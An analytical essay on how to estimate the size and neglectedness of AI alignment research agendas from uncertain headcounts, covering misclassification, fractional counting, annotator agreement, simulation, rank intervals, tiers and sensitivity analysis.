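Sorting individuals instead of organisations avoids that problem but tends to make small agendas look too big. Suppose 5 people work on an agenda and 200 work in a neighbouring area. If a survey misfiles 20% of the agenda's members under the neighbouring area, and 2% of the neighbouring area's members under the agenda, the agenda loses 1 person and gains 4. The survey then counts 8 people on the agenda instead of 5, and puts its neglectedness at 12.5% instead of 20%. The neighbouring area's count only drops from 200 to 197, and the total is still 205.

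The survey misclassifies outsiders at a tenth of the rate at which it misclassifies members, but there are forty times as many outsiders, so it wrongly includes four outsiders for every member it misses. Similarly, most positive results in screening for a rare disease can be false even though the test is rarely wrong about a healthy person.

With the same error rates and the same 200 outsiders, agendas of other sizes come out like this on average:

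| True members | Members kept | Outsiders added | Recorded | Apparent ÷ true neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 1.14 |

An agenda with 20 members gains as many researchers through misclassification as it loses. A smaller agenda gains more than it loses, so it looks less neglected than it is. The errors also shrink the relative differences between small agendas. An agenda with 10 people is five times the size of one with 2, but it appears only about twice as large in the survey. A donor who used these counts to find neglected agendas would underrate the smallest ones.

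The 2% rate assumes that the agenda has a large neighbour that people easily confuse with it. Errors spread evenly would do less damage. If a survey misfiled 15% of the field's 600 technical FTEs at random among 70 agendas, each agenda would gain about 1.3 people who didn't belong. An agenda of 5 would lose 0.75 of its own members and end up with a count of about 5.5. Only an agenda with one or two people would be badly distorted.

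### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, one can work backwards from the recorded count. Let N be the true headcount, a the share of members that the survey misses, and b the share of outsiders that it wrongly includes. Then

recorded count = (1 − a)·N + b·(total − N)

and solving for N gives

N = (recorded count − b·total) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (8 − 0.02 × 205) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.02) = 3.9 / 0.78 = 5, which is the true count.

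Unfortunately, the answer depends heavily on b:

| Assumed b | Corrected headcount | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 2% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 3% | 2.4 | 42% |
| 4% | −0.3 | meaningless |

The corrected headcount depends much less on *a* than on *b*. Changing *a* from 20% to 10% or 30% moves the headcount only to 4.4 or 5.7. For an agenda this small, each extra percentage point of *b* adds 2 people to the recorded count, while each extra point of *a* removes 0.05 people.

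Estimating b, the share of outsiders the survey misfiles, precisely would take a lot of work. Suppose someone checks 100 outsiders and finds that the survey misfiled 2 of them. The chance of that result is 18% if b is 1% and 23% if b is 3%, so the check barely helps distinguish between the two rates.

Even if an analyst knew both rates exactly, the estimate would vary by chance, because the number of misfiled outsiders won't be exactly 4 every time. The recorded count has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a count of 6 or 10 would be unremarkable. The formula would convert those counts to estimates of 2.4 and 7.6 researchers. About 4% of the time, it would give a negative number.

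For a small agenda, it's easier to look up the eight recorded people than to use the formula. Removing the four who don't belong leaves a count of 4, which gives a neglectedness of 25% instead of the true 20%. The remaining error comes from the one missing member, and a rough guess at a, the share of true members who were recorded, is enough to correct it. With a at 0.8, the corrected count is 4 / 0.8 = 5.

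### One person under several agendas

The shallow review lists people under several agendas, which is more realistic than assigning each person to only one, but it doesn't show how they divide their time.

Suppose five interpretability researchers each spend a fifth of their time on agenda A, and three other people work full time on agenda B. Agenda A has 1 FTE and agenda B has 3, so A is three times as neglected. Different counting rules give different answers:

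| Counting rule | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual FTEs | 1 | 3 |
| Each person under their main agenda only | 0 | 3 |
| Each person in full under every agenda they work on | 5 | 3 |
| Each person split equally among their agendas | 2.5 | 3 |

The first of these rules gives A no researchers, so its neglectedness is undefined. Counting everyone in full makes A look less neglected than B, when it is actually more neglected. Splitting each person equally among their agendas, which bibliometricians call fractional counting, ranks the two correctly but still puts A at two and a half times its real size. All of these rules will most distort estimates for small agendas that rely mainly on people who spend most of their time on other agendas.

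If everyone worked on the same number of agendas, counting each person in full under each of their agendas would inflate every headcount by about the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

McAleese counts Steven Byrnes as 1 FTE and the only person working on brain-like AGI safety, an agenda about the circuitry behind human social instincts. The shallow review lists Byrnes there and also under reinforcement-learning safety. Splitting Byrnes equally between the two would double the neglectedness of brain-like AGI safety, from 100% to 200%, and raise the count for reinforcement-learning safety from 29 FTEs to 29.5.

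There is a case for counting people in full, though, because one piece of work can help several agendas at once. The shallow review lists *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* under character training, emergent misalignment (where training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely), and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training). If the same week of research advances all three, each agenda did get a week of work.

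If a researcher whose work spans three agendas is counted under all three, the headcounts add up to more than the size of the field. A newcomer who does similar work should then also get credit under all three agendas. Someone who divides by the larger headcounts but credits the newcomer with only one agenda will underestimate the value of joining.

### How often sorters disagree

Nobody seems to have measured a and b for a list of alignment researchers. The closest evidence, from studies that classified papers, suggests that it is unusually hard to decide what counts as safety.

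In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had one person and two language models sort 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology into six categories. A paper could belong to more than one category. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the person and each model was 0.88 for privacy, but 0.53 and 0.51 for "Machine Ethics & Safety", the lowest of the six.

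The labels that Gupta and colleagues published show what a kappa of about 0.5 can look like. After a second review, in which the human reviewer saw the two models' suggestions, the reviewer had about 20 papers under ethics and safety. Claude Sonnet 5 also had about 20, but only about a dozen papers were on both lists. The totals match because the disagreements happen to cancel. The other model, Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, put about 30 papers in the category.

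Sonnet put nine papers under ethics and safety that the person did not, and the person had filed eight of those under robustness alone. Most were about attacks on language models or defences against them, which could reasonably go under either heading. The 2% rate represents this kind of confusion between neighbouring categories, but the rate here was higher. If the person's labels are right, Sonnet wrongly included about 7% of the papers from outside the category. At that rate, an agenda with 200 people in neighbouring areas would wrongly gain 14 of them. Two narrower agendas might be easier to tell apart than safety and robustness, so 7% shouldn't be treated as a typical value of b.

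Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative here than the percentage of decisions on which two sorters agree. If 5 people out of 205 belong to an agenda, a sorter who puts nobody in it classifies about 98% of people correctly but reports a headcount of zero. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which coded how language-technology papers report their use of human annotators, found rare categories where raw agreement was high but agreement corrected for chance was low or negative.

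*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a much larger study, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences to examine how safety research treats racial harm. Of the 2,182 papers it classified as safety, 761 were about interpretability, 14 about scheming and deception, and 2 about control. These counts cover only main-track conference papers, and much control research appears elsewhere. The shallow review lists 22 outputs on control from about a year. Still, misfiling one in a thousand of the other safety papers as control would have been enough to double the control count.

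To check the sorting, Silva ran a second language model on a sample of the papers. The two models assigned 85% of them to the same broad group, with a kappa of 0.83. These figures probably overstate how well the models would agree on agendas. The sample included both ethics and safety papers, and the second model already had each paper's ethics or safety label. Control, scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations also fall in one group, so the models count as agreeing even if they confuse these agendas with each other.

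Silva's first step was to decide which papers concerned safety or ethics. The two models disagreed on 30 papers in the sample, and one of the study's authors judged the main model wrong on 18, each time for keeping a paper it should have removed. Silva had told it to keep doubtful papers because a second, more careful step would follow, and that step removed 31% of the safety candidates. Stopping after the first step would give a low a and a high b, which is a bad combination for counting a small agenda.

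Studies disagree partly because they define safety differently. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) had used keywords and a language model to sort papers from many of the same conferences. Silva's first step classified only 27% of their safety papers as safety, compared with 81% of their ethics papers as ethics. Roytburg and Miller had defined safety more broadly, to include robustness and explainability. Neither study is necessarily wrong, but an agenda near the boundary of safety could gain or lose most of its members depending on which definition a survey uses.

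Neither Silva nor Gupta and colleagues had two people sort the same safety papers independently, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the models. Studies of other subjects suggest that the models' share depends on whether the categories are fixed in advance. For *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026), two people sorted papers about AI music into fixed categories and agreed with a kappa of 0.93. A language model matched their reconciled labels about 94% of the time. Even a 6% error rate, though, would misclassify 12 out of 200 people.

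People agree far less when they also have to invent the categories. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked two people to organise the papers cited in ten surveys of research on language models. The two agreed at only 23%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is identical grouping. Language models agreed with the published surveys at 36%. Low scores don't mean that anyone made a mistake, since there are many sensible ways to divide up a literature. But alignment has no official list of agendas, so whoever compiles a survey has to invent the categories as well as sort work into them.

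### What language models get wrong

Shallow Review tried to automate some of that work. It reports that neither asking a language model to revise its list of agendas to fit the papers nor automatic clustering worked well. The model that pre-sorted its links also made the systematic omissions described earlier.

Repeating the classification doesn't average out such errors, because a model that labels every paper about monitoring a model's reasoning as interpretability will do so each time. Comparing two models helps only where they disagree, so the check missed any paper on which both made the same mistake, as Silva acknowledges.

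Finding the papers is a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave seven AI research agents the topic of each survey and asked them to find the literature. The best agent found 21% of the papers the experts cited, and three newer agents reached at most 25%. If an agent mostly finds well-known work, a small agenda could disappear from the count before the sorting begins.

The AE Studio entry had a different kind of error. It included invented paper titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The AE Studio commenter described them as plausible-sounding composites of themes in the company's work, and didn't know how many other entries had the same fault. The company's real outputs include a paper on language models that report subjective experience and one on the mechanics of how they predict text. Anyone sorting by title would put the invented papers and the real ones in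 quite different categories.

Even the correct titles would do little to identify the agenda, because it has no fixed subject and is held together mainly by the company that pursues it, AE Studio. Silva's models and those of Gupta and colleagues used only titles and abstracts. Sorting this way would probably scatter AE Studio's papers among several other agendas and record few or none of its 15 FTEs under the right one.

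Checking everything by hand was feasible for a review that ended up with about 800 links, but its editors expect the field to outgrow that approach eventually, even with help from language models.

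## What simulation shows about neglectedness and rankings

Most people who use headcounts won't check every name behind them, but they can still learn from rough counts if they carry the uncertainty through the calculation instead of dividing by a single number. If an agenda has between 1 and 10 FTEs, its neglectedness is between 10% and 100%. A simulation shows how likely the values in that range are and how often one agenda turns out to be smaller than another. It adds no information about the agendas, so the accuracy of its results depends on the ranges entered.

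### The procedure

The method is standard in the science of measurement. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from a committee of international measurement bodies, divides the work into three stages. Formulation means writing down the formula and giving each input a probability distribution, such as a lognormal fitted to an agenda's published range. Propagation is the Monte Carlo step, which here means drawing a headcount for each agenda, calculating 1/N, ranking the agendas from smallest to largest, and repeating this about 10,000 times. Summarising means reducing the results to an average, a standard deviation and an interval. For each agenda, the useful summaries are its average neglectedness and the intervals that contain the middle 90% of its neglectedness values and of its ranks.

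With 10,000 draws, the estimate of a true probability of 10% is typically off by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty in the results comes from the choice of distributions. The figures below are the values that a very long simulation would converge to.

OIML recommends simulation when the formula is far from a straight line, the result is lopsided, or the uncertainty is about as large as the estimate. All three conditions hold for small headcounts. The usual shortcut replaces the curve 1/N with its tangent at the average headcount. For a lognormal with a 90% interval from 1 to 10, the average is 4.0 FTEs and the standard deviation is 3.2. The shortcut gives a neglectedness of 25%, with a 90% interval from −8% to 57%. Neglectedness cannot be negative, and the correct interval is 10% to 100%.

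A skewed distribution has more than one reasonable 90% interval. The interval from 10% to 100% leaves out 5% of the draws at each end, while the shortest interval that contains 90% of the draws runs from 5% to 79%. The first is more convenient here because a reader who knows only the headcount interval can check it by dividing one by each end, which doesn't work for the shortest interval.

People who evaluate charities use the same approach. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours on an uncertainty analysis of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, and still said they were uncertain about many of their own uncertainties. Simulating headcounts takes much less work because it needs only one distribution per agenda, but the same doubt applies to the width of each distribution.

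### The average of 1/N

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* doesn't say how likely its ranges are to contain the true number. If we treat a range of 1 to 10 FTEs as the 90% interval of a lognormal, the median m is 3.2 FTEs and the log spread σ is again 0.70.

For a lognormal, the averages have simple formulas:

average headcount = m·e^(σ²/2) = 3.16 × 1.28 = 4.04

average neglectedness = (1/m)·e^(σ²/2) = 0.316 × 1.28 = 0.404

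Dividing 1 by the average headcount gives 0.248. The average neglectedness is 1.63 times as large, and the ratio is always e^(σ²).

A count of 4 FTEs, give or take 2, has the same upward bias, but the bias is larger here because the range is wider and 1/N rises steeply when N is small. If an agenda is equally likely to have 1 person or 10, its neglectedness (1/N) averages 55%, but calculating it from the average headcount of 5.5 gives only 18%.

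The size of the gap depends on the ratio between the ends of the range, so it is a factor of 1.63 both for an agenda with 1 to 10 FTEs and for one with 10 to 100. The factor is 1.27 for a range of 1 to 5 and only 1.05 for 5 to 10. Someone who has narrowed a headcount to within a factor of two can therefore divide by the average with little error.

### Changing the assumptions

Other readings of the same range give quite different averages:

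| Reading of "1 to 10" | Median headcount | Average headcount | Average neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 90% interval | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Lognormal, 80% interval | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Lognormal, 50% interval | 3.2 | 13.6 | 1.36 |
| Every value from 1 to 10 equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.26 |
| Every whole number from 1 to 10 equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.29 |

The uniform distribution in the fourth row lowers average neglectedness from 0.40 to 0.26 because it makes large headcounts more likely. It puts half the probability above 5.5 FTEs, compared with about a fifth for the lognormal in the first row. The uniform distribution also rules out any headcount outside the range. That seems too confident for the smallest agendas, which may have less than one full-time researcher between them.

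Reading the range as a 50% interval instead of a 90% interval has a much larger effect. It raises the log spread from 0.70 to 1.71 and average neglectedness to 136%. A quarter of the draws then have less than one FTE, and those draws account for 85% of the average. Most of the increase therefore comes from simulated agendas with a few hours of work a week, where 1/N greatly exaggerates what a full-time newcomer adds. The formula for adding one whole person, ln(1 + 1/N), is less sensitive to the choice of interval. Its average rises by 60%, from 0.32 to 0.51, while the average of 1/N more than triples.

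Comparing the shallow review's ranges with McAleese's figures gives a little evidence about which reading is better. Both sources cover five of the same agendas, and three of McAleese's figures fall inside the review's ranges. If the ranges were sound 90% intervals and McAleese's figures were correct, three or fewer would fall inside only about 8% of the time, which might suggest that the ranges are too narrow to be 90% intervals. But the other two figures fall outside because the sources count different things, so they are weak evidence of how well the editors judged their own ranges. The 90% reading is a reasonable starting point, and anyone who uses it should also try a wider one.

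Using the average also favors agendas with vaguer headcounts. If the review's single figure of 3 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda is exact, that agenda's neglectedness is 33%. An agenda with a range of 1 to 10 FTEs has a slightly lower median neglectedness, 32%, but a higher average, 40%. If that range is correct, so is the higher average, because the agenda might have only one person. But a surveyor who spends less time on an agenda, and so reports a wider range around the same midpoint, makes it look more valuable to join.

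### Ten agendas with the same range

The ten agendas that share the range 1 to 10 include natural abstractions, tiling agents, steganography evals (tests of whether models can hide messages in their outputs) and hyperstition studies (research on how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour). If we know only the ranges, each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of being the smallest.

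The simulation still spreads them out in every draw. When a computer draws ten headcounts from the same distribution and sorts them, the typical result is:

1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.4, 4.1, 5.0, 6.4, 9.3

In a single draw, the largest agenda is eight or nine times the size of the smallest, so neglectedness runs from about 93% down to 11%. In the next draw, different agendas are the largest and smallest. The ten agendas probably differ a lot in size, but the ranges don't show which are small.

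Ten agendas can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, and the ranges make every order equally likely. A ranking based on a single draw, or on a best guess from each range, would look reliable but have no basis.

The names listed in the review's entries could also help show which agenda is smaller. The entry for tiling agents names one person, while the entry for high-actuation spaces, a theoretical agenda about AI systems built on unfamiliar kinds of hardware, names nine. If the number of names is proportional to the headcount, with an independent error that has a log spread of 0.70, combining the names with the range raises the probability that tiling agents is the smaller agenda from 50% to 94%. The probability is lower if the names are less reliable than this assumes.

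The chance of being the most neglected is a poor way to compare agendas whose headcount ranges differ in width. Suppose the learning-theoretic agenda, with exactly 3 FTEs, joins the ten. It has a 53% chance of being smaller than any particular one of them, but it is smaller than all ten in only 0.2% of draws. Each of the others is the smallest in about 10%. A donor who sorted agendas by their chance of being the most neglected would therefore put the learning-theoretic agenda last because its headcount is better known.

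### Comparing two agendas

Comparing agendas in pairs avoids that problem. If the headcounts are lognormal and independent, with medians m₁ and m₂ and log spreads σ₁ and σ₂, the probability that the first agenda is smaller is

Φ( ln(m₂/m₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Tiling agents, for example, has a range of 1 to 10 people. Asymptotic guarantees, an agenda that tries to prove that a safety process would work given enough data and training, has a range of 5 to 10, so its median is 7.1 and its log spread is 0.21. The logarithm of the ratio of medians is 0.80, and the combined spread is 0.73. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.10, and Φ(1.10) is 0.86, so there is an 86% chance that fewer people work on tiling agents than on asymptotic guarantees.

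| First range | Second range | First is smaller, if the ranges are 90% intervals | First is smaller, if they are 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 66% | 57% |
| 1 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 86% | 67% |
| 5 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 98% | 81% |
| 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 99% | 83% |

There is only a 66% chance that brain-like AGI safety is smaller than natural abstractions, even though it looks like the smallest agenda, being the only one with a range of 1 to 5. Both ranges start at 1, and the gap between their medians, 2.2 and 3.2, is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

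The comparison between natural abstractions and chain-of-thought monitoring, at 10 to 100, is much less likely to be wrong. The two ranges meet at 10, so the order would be wrong only if the natural abstractions headcount were near or above the top of its range while the chain-of-thought monitoring headcount was near or below the bottom of its own. If each range had only a 50% chance of containing the true number, this comparison would still be wrong about one time in six.

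### Shared and independent errors

These probabilities assume that errors in different headcounts are independent. Undercounting every agenda by the same share leaves the ranking unchanged, but an error in a single count can change it. Suppose three agendas have 4, 6 and 10 people. If a survey misses half the people on the largest and nobody on the others, the largest appears to have 5 people and ranks as more neglected than the one with 6.

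A ranking depends only on the differences between agendas. In *csranks*, a paper about software for ranking with uncertain data, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) use the standard formula for the variance of a difference:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the errors in A and B move together. If the errors have the same variance and always move together, the right-hand side is zero and the difference between A and B is exact, however uncertain each is separately.

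For headcounts, A and B are the logarithms of the counts, because a survey that misses a fixed share of people shifts every logarithm by the same amount. In the next table, the uncertainty about each agenda stays fixed at a log spread of 0.70, and only the share of the variance common to all agendas changes. The second column is for the total of ten agendas, each with a range of 1 to 10. The third is for two agendas whose medians differ by a factor of two.

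| Shared part of the variance | Typical error in the total of ten agendas | Chance of ordering two agendas correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 76% |
| Half | 56% | 84% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% |
| All | 80% | 100% |

Errors that are independent across agendas partly cancel in the total, but they do the most harm to a ranking because they change the order of the agendas. Shared errors don't cancel in the total, but they do less harm to the ranking. A survey can therefore rank agendas well even if it badly misestimates the size of the field, and a nearly correct total doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

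Some errors in the counts are probably shared. If every agenda has grown by 20% since the survey, all the headcounts are too low by the same factor. A strict rule about part-time work might also lower most headcounts by similar amounts. But the errors for the ten agendas each listed at 1 to 10 people can't all be shared, since that would require all ten to be the same size.

Misclassification is worse than independent error because it makes the covariance between two agendas' counts negative, which increases the variance of their difference. If one agenda has 3 people and another has 4, counting one person from the second in the first swaps the two counts.

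A simulation can include all of this. OIML advises using a joint distribution for inputs that aren't independent. To model a shared error, the simulation draws one factor that multiplies every headcount, then a separate factor for each agenda. To model misclassification, it can move people at random between neighbouring agendas. The modeller has to guess how much of the error is shared, and the table shows that this guess matters about as much as the width of the ranges.

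### Rank intervals

For 17 of the review's agendas, with independent errors and the ranges read as 90% intervals, simulation gives these ranks:

| Range | Number of agendas | Chance that each is the smallest | Average rank | Middle 90% of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 12% | 4.5 | 1 to 9 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 9% | 6.6 | 1 to 14 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | almost 0 | 11.7 | about 9 to 14 |
| 10 to 100 | 3 | almost 0 | 15.8 | 14 to 17 |

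A ranking by midpoints would put brain-like AGI safety first, yet it comes first in only 12% of the draws. The ten agendas estimated at 1 to 10 would tie for second place. Chetverikov and colleagues point out that ties can be numbered in several ways, so each of the ten could receive the best rank in the group (2), the worst (11) or the middle one (6.5). A table showing only "rank 2" would give a very different impression of the same agenda than one showing only "rank 11". The interval from 1 to 14 doesn't depend on how ties are numbered.

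Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) developed a stricter way to build rank intervals in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*. One of their examples ranks five areas of the United States by upward mobility, a measure of how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton has the third-highest estimate. They calculate the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with margins of error wide enough that they are likely to cover all four true differences at once. Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below, but Gordon and Jordan could be on either side, so Trenton's rank is between 2 and 4.

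If there are p areas, an area's best possible rank is one more than the number of areas clearly ahead of it, and its worst is p minus the number clearly behind it. The same method can show which areas might be among the best. Of the five areas, only Linton could be first, but four could be in the top two.

Even good data can leave wide intervals around a ranking. Chetverikov and colleagues applied the method to 2018 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom ranked 13th of 37 countries, with a 95% interval from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been in the top five. The bottom of the table was much clearer, and Colombia was almost certainly last.

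Applying the method to the 17 agendas gives even wider intervals than the simulation. This is only an analogy, because Mogstad and colleagues designed the method for estimates whose errors can be worked out from data, and here the editors' ranges stand in for measured errors. The log medians of a 1-to-10 agenda and a 10-to-100 agenda are 2.3 standard errors apart. That gap would be convincing for one comparison, but ranking an agenda means comparing it with 16 others, and being 90% confident in all 16 comparisons at once requires a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. So the method can't place any of the 1-to-10 agendas ahead of any other agenda, and their rank intervals run from 1 to 17. Brain-like AGI safety is clearly smaller than the three largest agendas, so its interval is 1 to 14.

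The simulation assumes that the ranges capture everything known about the headcounts. Under that assumption, an agenda with a range of 10 to 100 researchers ranks among the five smallest in fewer than one draw in a thousand. The stricter method's intervals are designed to contain the true rank at least 90% of the time whatever the true headcounts are, even when several are nearly equal. The simulation's intervals are probably more useful for ranges that experts have judged by eye, but the stricter ones are a reason not to read much into a rank.

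Simulation can also produce badly wrong rank intervals when the true values are close together. Mogstad and colleagues studied intervals made by resampling the data and ranking each sample, a method similar to Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's. They show that when true values are tied, the chance that such an interval contains the true rank falls toward zero as the number of items being ranked grows.

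A simulation that ranks agendas can count the same errors twice. Suppose ten agendas are exactly equal in size, and a survey estimates each headcount with a log spread of 0.70. One of them will have the lowest estimate by chance. If an analyst centres the simulation on these estimates and adds the same spread again, that agenda typically ranks first in about 45% of the draws, when the correct figure is 10%. Shrinking the estimates toward a typical headcount before the simulation reduces this problem. The review's ten identical ranges avoid it because they have the same centre, but replacing them with ten separate guesses would reintroduce it.

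### Tiers instead of ranks

A tier is a group of agendas that the data can't reliably put in order. The 17 agendas fall fairly naturally into two tiers. The lower tier has the 14 agendas whose ranges end at 10 or below, and the upper tier has the three whose ranges run from 10 to 100. If the ranges are 90% intervals, each agenda in the lower tier has at least a 98% chance of being smaller than any given agenda in the upper tier. Numbering the agendas from 1 to 17 would require 16 claims about which agenda comes before the next, and most would be little better than guesses.

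Tiers are less misleading than ranks only if their boundaries follow gaps that the data support. Cutting a ranked list into equal parts doesn't achieve that. Mogstad and colleagues discuss an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county that helped low-income families move to high-mobility neighbourhoods, which the organisers defined as the third with the highest estimates of upward mobility. But the estimates were so uncertain that a neighbourhood's place in that third may have been due to chance. A list of the ten most neglected agendas would have the same fault if the tenth and eleventh had the same range.

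Even well-chosen tiers lose some information. Brain-like AGI safety is 98% likely to be smaller than asymptotic guarantees, though both are in the lower tier. They can't easily go in separate tiers, because the ten agendas at 1 to 10 aren't clearly different from either. The same thing happens in the mobility example, where Trenton is clearly ahead of Albany but Jordan isn't clearly different from either. Whoever draws up the tiers can add a note listing the pairs that are clearly different.

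The boundary between the tiers is also uncertain. Each of the ten agendas listed at 1 to 10 people has a 5% chance of having more than 10, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. The lower tier is therefore a list of agendas that are probably small, and it may include an exception or two.

Tiers can be made more reliable by requiring each comparison to hold under several assumptions. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) ranks societies by a welfare measure with an adjustable parameter, and counts one society as better than another only if it is clearly ahead at every value of the parameter in a chosen range. The equivalent for agendas would be to test each comparison twice, reading the ranges first as 90% intervals and then as 50% intervals. Someone who wanted at least 75% confidence under both readings could still say that each agenda in the lower tier is smaller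 than each one in the upper tier, and that brain-like AGI safety is smaller than asymptotic guarantees. They couldn't say that tiling agents is smaller than asymptotic guarantees, because that probability falls from 86% under the first reading to 67% under the second.

A published table could therefore give each agenda's tier, range of FTEs and average neglectedness, along with the assumptions behind them. Within a tier, agendas with identical ranges could be listed alphabetically so that readers don't mistake their order for a ranking.

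## Whether a better count would change the choice of agenda

A better count helps someone choose an agenda only if it could change their choice. Even perfect headcounts wouldn't be enough to make that choice, because marginal value also depends on importance and tractability, which nobody can look up and people disagree about a great deal. A simulation can show that one agenda is very likely smaller than another, but it can still be unclear which one should get the next researcher.

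### Break-even counts

The simplest test is to ask how wrong a count would have to be. Suppose agenda A has 3 people and agenda B has 30, but a donor judges B's importance times tractability, S·T, to be four times A's. Setting A's S·T to 1, the marginal values are

A: 1/3 = 0.33

B: 4/30 = 0.13

A is ahead by a factor of 2.5, so it stays ahead until its true headcount passes 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. In general,

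break-even headcount for A = (headcount of B) × (S·T of A) / (S·T of B)

The donor should still choose A if the survey missed four people on A, but should choose B if the survey missed five. B's count matters much less, because it would have to fall from 30 to below 12 before B became the better choice.

McAleese's dataset has 11 FTEs on AI control and 8 on agent foundations. Someone who thinks control's S·T is twice as high would choose control as long as it had fewer than 16 FTEs, so an undercount of five would remove its advantage. An error of that size is quite possible. Counting people at the large organisations could raise control to about 25 FTEs, which would make agent foundations the better choice.

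The break-even count also depends on the formula. Using ln(1 + 1/N) for A and B only moves it from 7.5 to 7.1, but adding 10 to each count for work the survey didn't cover has a much larger effect. B then leads by 0.100 to 0.077, and A would match it only if nobody worked on A, so a donor who accepts adding 10 has no reason to check A's count.

Personal fit can matter as much. The 80,000 Hours career review *AI safety technical research* directs strong software engineers toward empirical work and people with a very strong mathematical background toward theoretical alignment. If a newcomer would be twice as productive on B as on A, A's break-even headcount drops to 3.75, and missing one person in the count of A reverses the choice.

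### Changing one input at a time

Calculating a break-even count is a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The analyst varies one input, holds the others at their best estimates and sees how the result changes. This is easy to do and to explain, but it misses combinations of errors.

Suppose A's headcount could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, and B's S·T could be 2 to 8 times A's. Changing only A's headcount to 6 leaves A ahead by a factor of 1.25, and so does changing only B's S·T to 8 times A's. Making both changes puts B ahead by a factor of 1.6, so an analyst who tested them only separately would be too confident in choosing A. If the two ranges are independent lognormal 90% intervals, B is the better choice about 6% of the time, compared with 1.5% when only one of the inputs varies.

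The problem gets worse with more inputs. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the faces but never the corners, and every point tested lies within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% did not properly explore combinations of inputs.

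Saltelli and colleagues recommend global methods, which vary all the inputs together. They make an exception for models known to be linear, where each input has the same effect whatever the others are. The three-factor formula isn't linear, but its logarithm is, which makes a global analysis unusually easy here.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the count

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

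ln(marginal value) = ln S + ln T − ln N

If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the count's share of the total is

share = Var(ln N) / (Var(ln S) + Var(ln T) + Var(ln N))

For this model, that share is what Saltelli and colleagues call the first-order sensitivity index. It is the fraction by which the variance of the result would fall, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input. Researchers can use it to decide which input to investigate further.

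In the next table, "tenfold" means the top of the 90% interval is ten times the bottom, as in 1 to 10 FTEs. The interval for S·T covers importance and tractability together.

| Uncertainty in the headcount | Uncertainty in S·T | Count's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Tenfold | 8% |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 50% |
| Tenfold | Hundredfold | 20% |
| Tenfold | Thousandfold | 10% |
| Hundredfold | Tenfold | 80% |

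In the third row, the tenfold interval for the headcount has a log spread of 0.70 and the hundredfold interval has one of 1.40. The variances are therefore 0.49 and 1.96, and the headcount accounts for 0.49/2.45, or 20%, of the total. The 90% interval for marginal value is about 172-fold, and an exact count of the people working on the agenda would only narrow it to a hundredfold.

These shares describe a single agenda. Some of the uncertainty about S·T, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, applies to every agenda and cancels when two agendas are compared. If half the variance in S·T is common to both agendas and the counting errors are independent, the count's share of the uncertainty about which agenda is better rises from 20% to 33%.

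The errors in N and S may also be related. An analyst who defines an agenda too broadly will probably overestimate both its headcount and its importance, and the two errors partly offset each other. Adding the variances would then overstate the total uncertainty.

### How uncertain importance and tractability are

The best evidence on S·T is a survey from early 2025, reported in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, 53 took part. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew: that solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

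Each area's score for "promise" is the product of its two average ratings and does not depend on headcounts. Among the 76 areas with enough ratings, the lowest score was 4.67, for research on how training searches for good solutions, and the highest was 21.25, for forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow.

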